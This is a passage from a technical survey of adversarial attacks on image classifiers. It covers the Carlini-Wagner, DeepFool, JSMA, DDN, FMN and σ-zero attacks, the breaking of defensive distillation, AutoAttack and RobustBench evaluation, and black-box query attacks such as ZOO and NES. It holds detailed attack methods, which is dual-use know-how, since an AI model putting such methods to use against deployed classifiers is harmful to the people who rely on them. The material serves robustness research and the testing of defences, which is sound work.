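### Why L0 and L∞ need different searches

Gradient descent cannot minimise the L0 norm directly because the norm's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Reducing a pixel's change from 0.3 to 0.2, for example, leaves the number of changed pixels the same. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack instead runs the L2 attack repeatedly, starting with all pixels free to change. After each successful run, it estimates how much each pixel's change contributes to lowering f and freezes the least useful pixel at its original value. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 attack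 returns the last adversarial example it found.

The estimate multiplies the size of a pixel's change by the slope of f with respect to that pixel. A change of 0.2 with a slope of 0.1 contributes 0.02, while a change of 0.05 with a slope of 3 contributes 0.15, so the attack freezes the first pixel even though it changed more. When the attack instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, it ended up changing 1.5 times as many pixels. The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so it may miss a smaller set of pixels that would also work.

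The L∞ norm has a gradient, but that gradient acts only on the largest change. Suppose two pixel values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. A step may lower the first change to 0.48 while reducing f raises the second to 0.51, and the next step may do the reverse. The search then alternates between the two and makes little progress.

The L∞ attack replaces the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

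c·f(x + δ) + Σ_i max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.45, the penalty reduces both changes at once. The attack starts with the threshold τ at 1, multiplies it by 0.9 each time it finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, and stops when it can't find one. Reducing τ from 1 to 0.013 takes about 41 steps. In both variants, each round starts from the previous solution, and the attack begins with a very low c and doubles it until the search succeeds.

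### DeepFool and JSMA

The main earlier rivals under the L2 and L0 norms both date from 2015. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) removed the constant c by solving a linear version of the problem exactly. At the current image, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class by dividing the logit gap by the length of the gradient difference, as in the earlier formula for linear classifiers. It moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the label changes. If the gap is linear, starts at 2 and has a gradient of length 4, one step of 0.5 reaches the boundary. If the gap curves, as in 2 − 4r + r² at distance r, successive steps reach distances of 0.5, 0.583 and 0.586, approaching the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

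For the L∞ norm, DeepFool divides the gap by the sum of the absolute slopes and changes every pixel value by the result. This is like an FGSM step, except that the attack calculates the step size from the distance to the boundary.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. For one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, and its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm. L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds per image, and its perturbations averaged 2.4%. But DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, without looking for a closer point on the boundary, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the smallest perturbation.

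The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), is a targeted attack designed to change few pixels. It computes the Jacobian, a table of the slopes of every output with respect to every input value. If increasing a pixel raises the target class's output and lowers the sum of the other outputs, the pixel's score, or saliency, is the product of the sizes of these two effects. Otherwise its score is zero. The attack changes the highest-scoring pixels by a large fixed amount, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until it reaches the target class or a limit on the number of changed pixels.

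*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) calls the two conditions overly strict. Few single pixels meet both, so JSMA scores pairs. Suppose one pixel raises the target class by 5 and the other classes by a total of 1, while a second pixel lowers the target by 1 and the other classes by a total of 4. Each pixel scores zero alone, but together they raise the target by 4 and lower the other classes by 3, for a score of 12.

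Searching over pairs makes the attack computationally demanding on large images. Carlini and Wagner estimated that checking all pairs in a 299 by 299 colour photograph would take about 2^36 (69 billion) operations at every step. Computing the Jacobian also takes more work than computing the gradient of one loss. According to *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), researchers have largely overlooked this extra computation in both JSMA and DeepFool.

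### The 2016 comparison

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with these earlier ones on 1,000 images from each dataset. For the L∞ norm, they let FGSM and the iterative sign method try different budgets and kept the smallest one that worked. The table shows the mean L∞ size of successful perturbations and the success rate for random targets:

| Images | Carlini-Wagner | Iterative sign method | FGSM |
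|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.16, 100% | 0.19, 100% | 0.26, 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.013, 100% | 0.014, 100% | 0.029, 51% |
| ImageNet | 0.006, 100% | 0.01, 99% | 0.064, 2% |

On ImageNet, FGSM almost never reached a chosen class, but the iterative method nearly always did. On CIFAR-10, the iterative method's perturbations were only slightly larger than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and with the easiest target they were smaller, averaging 0.0078 against 0.0092. This contradicts Carlini and Wagner's statement that their attacks produced less distortion in every case.

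Their advantage was larger under the other norms. On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack with the easiest target produced perturbations with an average L2 norm of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. For random targets on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the better version of JSMA. But the L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack needed more than a few minutes per image.

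### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test a defence that earlier methods could hardly break. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a technique for transferring what a large network has learned to a smaller one. Their version, defensive distillation, uses two networks of the same size and a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T:

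1. Train the first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record its output probabilities for the training images. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train the second network on these probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set T to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected the recorded probabilities to prevent overconfidence, since they show which classes resemble each other. They also calculated that if the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature reduces the slope of every output probability, which should make the network less sensitive to small changes in the image. They believed this benefit would remain after the temperature returned to 1, because the weights do not change, but said this needed further formal analysis.

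Defensive distillation appeared very effective. Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to attack 100 test images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes and changing at most 112 values per image. On MNIST, distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% (later papers usually round these figures to 95% and 0.5%). On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

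Distillation at T = 100 increased the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient smaller than 10^−40 from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. This suggested a problem, though Papernot and colleagues took it as evidence of a smoother, more robust network.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a different explanation. Papernot and colleagues' calculation held the logits fixed, but training at a higher temperature makes them larger. A network trained at T = 100 has to learn logits of (500, 300, 100, 0) to produce the probabilities that logits of (5, 3, 1, 0) give at T = 1. When T returns to 1, the learned logits stay a hundred times too large, and the computer rounds the small probabilities and their gradients to zero, as in the scaled example earlier. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed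 to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker but its adversarial examples remain. L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because the gradients of the output probabilities were almost always zero. The version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used against distillation also failed because it relied on those probabilities.

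JSMA's original version uses logits, so its gradients do not vanish, but it failed too because it gives changes in every logit the same weight, however unlikely the class. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, even though the model still has almost no chance of predicting the least likely class. Larger logits make such rejections more common.

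Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation with small changes to JSMA. They divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax, used the gradients of the resulting probabilities, and replaced JSMA's product with a difference. On a distilled MNIST network, the modified attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, though they had tuned the changes to JSMA for distilled networks.

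Their three new attacks needed no repair, because they use the logit margin, which does not pass through the softmax. All three succeeded on 100% of the images from distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For random targets, the mean perturbation sizes were:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
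| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the mean L2 length of the perturbations rose by about 80%, to 0.60. The perturbations were still very small, since a length of 0.60 is equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 values by less than three brightness levels. Raising the distillation temperature didn't make networks more robust to Carlini and Wagner's attack. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and mean L2 length was −0.05, although JSMA's success rate fell rapidly over the same range.

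Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with a high κ and gave the resulting images to a distilled one. Images that the first network misclassified more strongly were more likely to fool the second. Nearly all the images fooled the distilled network at κ = 40, while κ = 20 was enough when both networks were ordinary.

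Dividing the logits by T should also have restored FGSM, but Carlini and Wagner found that distillation still resisted it, and they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a targeted gradient-sign attack can bypass the defence.

### Adjusting the radius instead of a penalty

Much of the Carlini-Wagner attack's computation goes into finding c. Rony and colleagues removed the constant in an L2 attack called decoupled direction and norm (DDN). The gradient decides the direction of the perturbation, and a simple rule decides its length:

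```
δ ← 0, ε ← 1
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of the cross-entropy at x + δ
    if x + δ causes an error: ε ← 0.95 · ε
    otherwise: ε ← 1.05 · ε
    δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂
    δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
return the shortest δ that caused an error
```

In the linear example, where the boundary is 0.5 away, the radius first rises to 1.05 because the original image is correctly classified. It then falls by 5% per step to 0.512, which still causes an error, and to 0.486, which does not. After that it alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Each rise and fall multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful radii shrink slowly, from 0.512 to 0.511 to 0.510. In a deep network, the direction also improves during these steps.

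DDN uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can grow by several orders of magnitude during a search. Dividing the gradient by its length keeps the steps the same size, but it cannot recover a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero.

Rony and colleagues compared 1,000 steps of DDN with a Carlini-Wagner attack that tried nine values of c, with up to 10,000 steps for each. These are the mean L2 lengths and total running times for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images:

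| Images | Carlini-Wagner | DDN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396, 14 minutes | 1.424, 15 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154, 30 minutes | 0.148, 48 seconds |
| ImageNet | 0.469, 35 hours | 0.362, 1.6 hours |

DDN was fast enough to use in adversarial training. On MNIST, the resulting network kept 87.2% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, against 67.3% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. The comparison favours DDN because Mądry and colleagues had trained theirs against L∞ perturbations.

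DDN's rule depends on rescaling, which does not suit every norm. For example, multiplying a perturbation by 0.95 does not change the number of altered pixels. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) introduced FMN, a version that works for the L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L∞ norms. FMN shortens a perturbation only when it exceeds the current radius. For L0, the radius is a number of entries, so FMN keeps that many of the largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

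FMN also estimates its starting radius instead of fixing it at 1. Until it finds an error, it sets

ε = ‖δ‖ + (logit gap) / (gradient size)

and this gives 0 + 2/4 = 0.5 at the first step of the linear example. The formula measures the gradient in the norm that matches the budget, such as the sum of absolute slopes for L∞. After the first error, FMN raises and lowers the radius by a percentage, as DDN does, but the percentage shrinks over the run so that the search settles near the boundary. It uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pintor and colleagues found that its perturbations were, on average, as small as or smaller than those of rival attacks in almost all cases.

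FMN still has settings that an attacker must choose. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) uses an automatic search to choose the loss, the optimiser and the schedule of step sizes, but leaves the rule for the radius unchanged. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with an unlimited radius so that the first steps can explore perturbations of any size.

### Following the boundary and counting smoothly

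The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) moves along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original image. Suppose the boundary is a straight line 0.5 away from the image. From a point on the line 0.8 away from the image, the attack must move about 0.62 along the line to reach the closest point. Pintor and colleagues report that FAB converges in relatively few steps, but each step requires solving an optimisation problem that takes a fair amount of computation. Unlike an older boundary attack, FAB doesn't need a misclassified image to start from.

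An attacker cannot use FAB to force a particular wrong label. Its "targeted" version runs once for each of several candidate classes and keeps the smallest perturbation that causes any misclassification. *Adversarial Frontiers* also uses targets to steer an untargeted search. Any misclassification counts as a success, even if a run towards "truck" ends at "dog".

*σ-zero* (2024) returns to the problem that the L0 norm has no useful gradient. It replaces the count of changed entries with a smooth approximation:

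Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, an unchanged value adds 0, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09 and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. The sum is therefore close to the true count when most changes are either zero or large. Its slope is about 16.5 at a change of 0.01 and 0.016 at a change of 0.5, so gradient descent pushes small changes towards zero and barely affects large ones. σ-zero reduces the classification loss until the input is misclassified, then reduces the approximate count, and returns to reducing the loss if the misclassification disappears. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack has to run a new L2 search each time it freezes a pixel, whereas σ-zero can remove many pixels in a single search.

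### Taking the shortest result for each image

An attack that finds short perturbations on ordinary networks may do badly on defended ones. Rony and colleagues ran three attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 93.1% under DeepFool, 73.0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 69.9% under DDN. Each perturbation found gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so an evaluator can keep the shortest one from any attack for each image. This reduced accuracy to 67.3%, which means that at least one of the other two attacks succeeded within the budget on some images where DDN did not.

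## AutoAttack: a fixed ensemble for testing defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, so they also choose the attack, its objective and its step size. A poor choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein found that this happened even in papers that tried to follow published guidelines for testing.

No single step size would have solved the problem, because the better choice differed between networks. Zhang and Wang reported in 2019 that their CIFAR-10 network kept 60.6% accuracy under attack. When Croce and Hein ran PGD on it with the DLR loss, accuracy was 55.69% with steps of ε/10 and 46.57% with steps of 2ε. On the network from Mądry and colleagues, the small steps worked better, leaving 46.49% accuracy compared with 48.13% for the large ones.

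Croce and Hein's alternative, AutoAttack, is a set of four attacks with the same settings for every network. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The equivalent for minimum-norm attacks, which have no fixed budget, is to run several and keep the shortest perturbation found. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

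### Auto-PGD

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, so the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations. A run begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region, and shortens them when they stop improving the objective.

In each iteration, Auto-PGD takes an ordinary projected gradient step from the current image x_k to a candidate z. It then mixes this step with the previous one:

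x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))

P is the projection onto the permitted region. The last term is momentum, which adds a quarter of the previous move to the next one.

The two-pixel example from the section on PGD shows the effect. Each value may change by at most 0.1, and the attack succeeds when m is positive. With a step size of 2ε = 0.2, ordinary PGD goes from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1) and then jumps between (−0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) forever. Auto-PGD takes the same first step, but momentum then breaks the cycle:

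| Step | a | b | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
| 2 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.174 |
| 3 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | −0.010 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.32 |

At step 3, the slope is positive for a and negative for b, so the two values now move in opposite directions. At step 5, m reaches its highest value in the region.

Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size halves if either of these conditions holds:

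- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first does not. Suppose the loss repeatedly rises from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, then drops back to 1.0. In the 16 steps between iterations 41 and 57, the loss rises 12 times, which is exactly 75%, so the first condition does not apply. But the highest loss is still 1.3, so the second condition halves the step size unless it was already halved at iteration 41.

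After each halving of the step size, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. If the step size halves at every checkpoint, it falls from 2ε to ε/64 by iteration 93. With a budget ε of 8 brightness levels, it falls from 16 levels to an eighth of a level.

The schedule depends on the total number of iterations, so a longer run spends more time exploring. In Croce and Hein's tests on two defences, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher.

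Croce and Hein then compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations. The six versions used three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. For each network, they compared Auto-PGD with the best of the six versions, which an evaluator could identify only by running them all. Auto-PGD still reduced accuracy further on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR.

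On average, Auto-PGD was only slightly stronger than the best single PGD setting, lowering mean accuracy by a further 0.8 percentage points with cross-entropy, 1.0 with the margin loss and 1.9 with DLR. It did worse than PGD mainly on networks where PGD worked best with steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that the defences in these networks distort the loss so badly that PGD with such large steps succeeds as a kind of informed random search.

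### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD twice, with different objectives, and adds two attacks of other kinds. FAB, from the previous section, follows the decision boundary towards the original image. Square Attack changes square patches at random and needs only the network's output scores. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted how many passes through the network each attack makes on an image that resists all of them:

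| Attack | Runs per image | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, untargeted, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 targets, 100 iterations each | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 targets, 100 iterations each | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |

The total is 9,727 passes. The attacks run in this order, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, so testing a weak network takes much less computation than testing a robust one.

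Targeted Auto-PGD uses the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image as its targets. Outside MNIST, it reduced accuracy further than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks. The largest difference was 12.5 percentage points, on a network with 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted version had an advantage in this comparison because it had nine runs per image, against five restarts for the untargeted version. On MNIST, the untargeted version did better on six of nine networks, but Square Attack was usually stronger than either.

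The targeted version of FAB is also practical on datasets with many classes. The untargeted version computes the gradient of every class's logit at each iteration, which takes too much time and memory for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein kept the cross-entropy attack untargeted because that version is widely used and worked best against randomised defences.

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 on ImageNet, and the classes with the highest scores are not always the easiest to reach. Melamed and colleagues therefore take the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, estimate the distance to each with the earlier formula for linear classifiers, and run targeted Auto-PGD on the nine with the shortest estimated distances. For one ImageNet photograph on which AutoAttack had failed, their method succeeded with a target that ranked 52nd by score.

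MALT takes 1,900 passes per image, about a fifth of AutoAttack's total. In its developers' tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it succeeded on every image that AutoAttack had broken and on some that AutoAttack had not. On the top entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, MALT lowered accuracy from AutoAttack's 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

### Results on 49 defended networks

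Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers, 43 trained against L∞ perturbations and six against L2. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one network. The gap was larger than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and larger than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a variant of PGD with 180 restarts, a test that needs far more computation.

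Some of the published figures covered only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few networks, so small gaps may have other causes. Sampling error cannot explain the large gaps, because the standard error for a test on 1,000 images is at most 1.6 percentage points.

The corrections also changed the ranking of the defences. Wang and Zhang had reported 66.9% robust accuracy for one of their 2019 networks, about 20 points more than the published figure for the network from Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, it scored 26.93%, about 17 points less than the Mądry network. The most robust networks all used some variant of adversarial training.

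Individual networks show why one attack is not enough. Pang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both published defences in 2020 that defeated some of the four attacks almost completely. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
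| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

The network from Pang and colleagues is 93.52% accurate on unaltered images, and attacking it with cross-entropy alone barely lowered that figure. With targeted DLR, the same search made the network misclassify every image. FAB found no adversarial examples for the network from Xiao and colleagues, whose accuracy stayed at 79.28%. That defence makes the network's output change abruptly as the image changes, so gradients are a poor guide for an attack. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, found far more errors.

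None of the four attacks was reliable on all 49 networks. Targeted Auto-PGD came closest, never falling more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four. On one network, Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy, while targeted Auto-PGD left 0.01%.

On the network from Wang and Zhang, FAB was the strongest single attack and lowered accuracy to 29.10%. Combining the results of all four attacks image by image lowered it to 26.93%, because FAB failed on more than 200 of the 10,000 test images where another attack succeeded. Averaging the four results would hide such weaknesses. For the network from Pang and colleagues, the average is 31.3%, although an adversarial example exists for every image. The *RobustBench* paper counts this kind of averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

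AutoAttack had little or no lead over specialised attacks on the networks that researchers had studied most. It left accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues 0.7 percentage points lower than the best entry in the public contest did, but it left accuracy on their MNIST network half a point higher. AutoAttack did almost as well as years of specialised work on these networks without being tuned to either of them.

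Two networks allow a more direct check because they come with a proof that some share of their answers cannot change within the budget. On MNIST, a network by Zhang and colleagues has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. The true value lies between the two, so AutoAttack missed errors on at most 0.64% of the images. A CIFAR-10 network from the same paper has a proven minimum of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. The gaps may be larger on other networks, since the training method for these two was designed to make such proofs possible.

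### Dropping parts of the ensemble

On most adversarially trained networks, the two Auto-PGD attacks find nearly all the errors. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, added the four attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one robust network with an L∞ budget, the results were:

| Attacks used | Success rate | Average passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 |
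| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 |

FAB and Square Attack accounted for more than three-quarters of the computation and added nothing to the success rate. The result was nearly the same on two other robust networks. On a fourth network, whose defence relies on masked gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Evaluators cannot know beforehand which kind of network they have, so leaving out Square Attack is risky when testing a new defence.

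*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that, on its networks, the full ensemble found no errors beyond those from Auto-PGD, and takes this as consistent with an absence of gradient masking. The result rules out only masking that FAB or Square Attack could have got around.

Other researchers shorten the test to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the number of iterations from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Every network in the paper went through the same test, so their results are comparable. Comparing them with published AutoAttack figures is less safe, because a shorter attack tends to miss some errors and a sample of 2,500 images has a standard error of almost one percentage point, which is more than the difference between many neighbouring entries in a ranking.

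### Randomised networks

A randomised network's output and gradient vary from run to run, so Auto-PGD computes the gradient 20 times at the same image and steps along the average, a technique called expectation over transformation. Averaging 20 independent gradients reduces the random part by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

Croce and Hein left FAB out for randomised defences because it returns images too close to the decision boundary to fool them reliably. They also modified Square Attack to accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes. In nine tests across several networks and two perturbation budgets, accuracy under attack was always lower than the published figure, by more than 10 percentage points in seven cases. The released version for randomised networks is smaller and runs only untargeted Auto-PGD, once with cross-entropy and once with DLR, according to the code's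 documentation, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

Tests with this version have since overestimated the robustness of some defences. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model that aims to remove both the noise and the adversarial perturbation before classification. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with averaged gradients generally succeeded more often than AutoAttack against this defence.

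*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traced part of the problem to an error in AutoAttack's code, which accepted an adversarial example after a single wrong output. An image that the network misclassifies in only one run out of ten may pass that check by luck, but the network will still label it correctly in nine out of ten later tests. The researchers changed the code to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. This lowered the measured accuracy of a defence called DiffPure from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the 55.96% obtained with PGD. The accuracy of a second defence fell from 57.81% to 46.88%, but the corrected AutoAttack took nearly 25 hours to test it, five times as long as PGD.

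### How RobustBench uses AutoAttack

RobustBench has used AutoAttack as its standard test since it began in October 2020. It accepts a network only if it meets three conditions:

- Its input gradients are not zero in general. This excludes, for example, defences that round the input to a few levels.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image.
- It does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, since computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or takes too much computation.

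The *RobustBench* paper argues that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on all of them. The rules may exclude a good defence, but the maintainers preferred that to publishing inflated figures. Submitters must also provide a public paper and share the network's weights so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a network without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

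AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. An attack with less information should not do better, so this result suggests that the gradients are misleading. The rule came from results on the network of Xiao and colleagues, where the gap was more than 10 points. With 30 restarts of Square Attack instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

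RobustBench's L∞ ranking for CIFAR-10 lists 98 defended networks, and anyone may submit a stronger attack on any of them. The ranking therefore gives each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any test has found. The two figures are equal for most of the networks and differ by more than one percentage point for only four. This is encouraging evidence that AutoAttack is reliable, but equal figures may also mean that nobody has tried a specialised attack on the network.

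The exceptions include some of the highest scores. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to an already trained network. Applied to the network with the best robust accuracy, it appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. A version of Auto-PGD that replaces the gradient of the added operation with an approximation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66% of the network without MeanSparse.

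Users of the ranking can miss such corrections. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the accuracy of 186 RobustBench networks on unaltered images with that of ordinary networks. He took the robustness figures from the AutoAttack column, and so named the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%.

### Limits of a fixed recipe

The standard version of AutoAttack covers only L∞ and L2 budgets, though a later extension adds L1. Its results do not measure robustness to changes outside those limits, and they normally cover only one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* criticises testing at a single budget. It also criticises using a fixed set of attacks, because this gives the evaluator no systematic way to trade attack strength against computation. The paper instead chooses minimum-norm attacks for a given number of queries, and these matched or beat AutoAttack on most of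 the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences it tested.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises AutoAttack as an unrealistically strong test, reporting that even simple detectors recognise almost all of its images at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. However, AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection. The result shows that a detector can recognise this attack's output, but an attacker who knew about the detector could add evading it to the objective.

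Because AutoAttack is public and its settings are fixed, designers may also keep a change that raises a defence's AutoAttack score even if it only obstructs the four attacks. For example, a defence with extra "dummy" classes can steer the attacks towards outputs that it treats as harmless. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that AutoAttack severely overstates the robustness of such defences.

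## Attacks without the target's gradients: queries and transfer

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need the target's gradients, which an outsider doesn't have. The outsider has to work from the target's scores, its labels alone, or a surrogate model.

### Measuring slopes with queries

An attacker can estimate the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel from two queries, one with the pixel value raised by a small amount h and one with it lowered by h. If h is 0.0001 and the loss is 0.4102 after the increase and 0.4098 after the decrease, the estimated slope is (0.4102 − 0.4098)/0.0002 = 2. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used this method, known as finite differences, to run the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack without backpropagation. The attacker had no access to the logits, so the attack used the logarithms of the output probabilities, which give the same margin because ln p_i − ln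 p_j = z_i − z_j.

An image for the Inception v3 network has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. Estimating one full gradient takes two queries per value, or 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore estimates the gradient for only 128 values at a time and updates those, using 256 queries per step. On large images, it also optimises a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 values, and enlarges it to full size.

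On CIFAR-10, every untargeted ZOO attack succeeded. The perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.200, against 0.180 for the same attack with real gradients, and each attack took 3.4 minutes instead of 12 seconds. On ImageNet, 1,500 steps (384,000 queries) fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of images, with perturbations about three times as long as those of the white-box attack. Targeted attacks took far more queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and tried to make the network label it "grand piano". They first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and only because they let the perturbation become finer during the search.

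### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds a random noise image u to the current image, then subtracts it, and compares the target's scores F:

gradient ≈ average of u · (F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)) / 2σ

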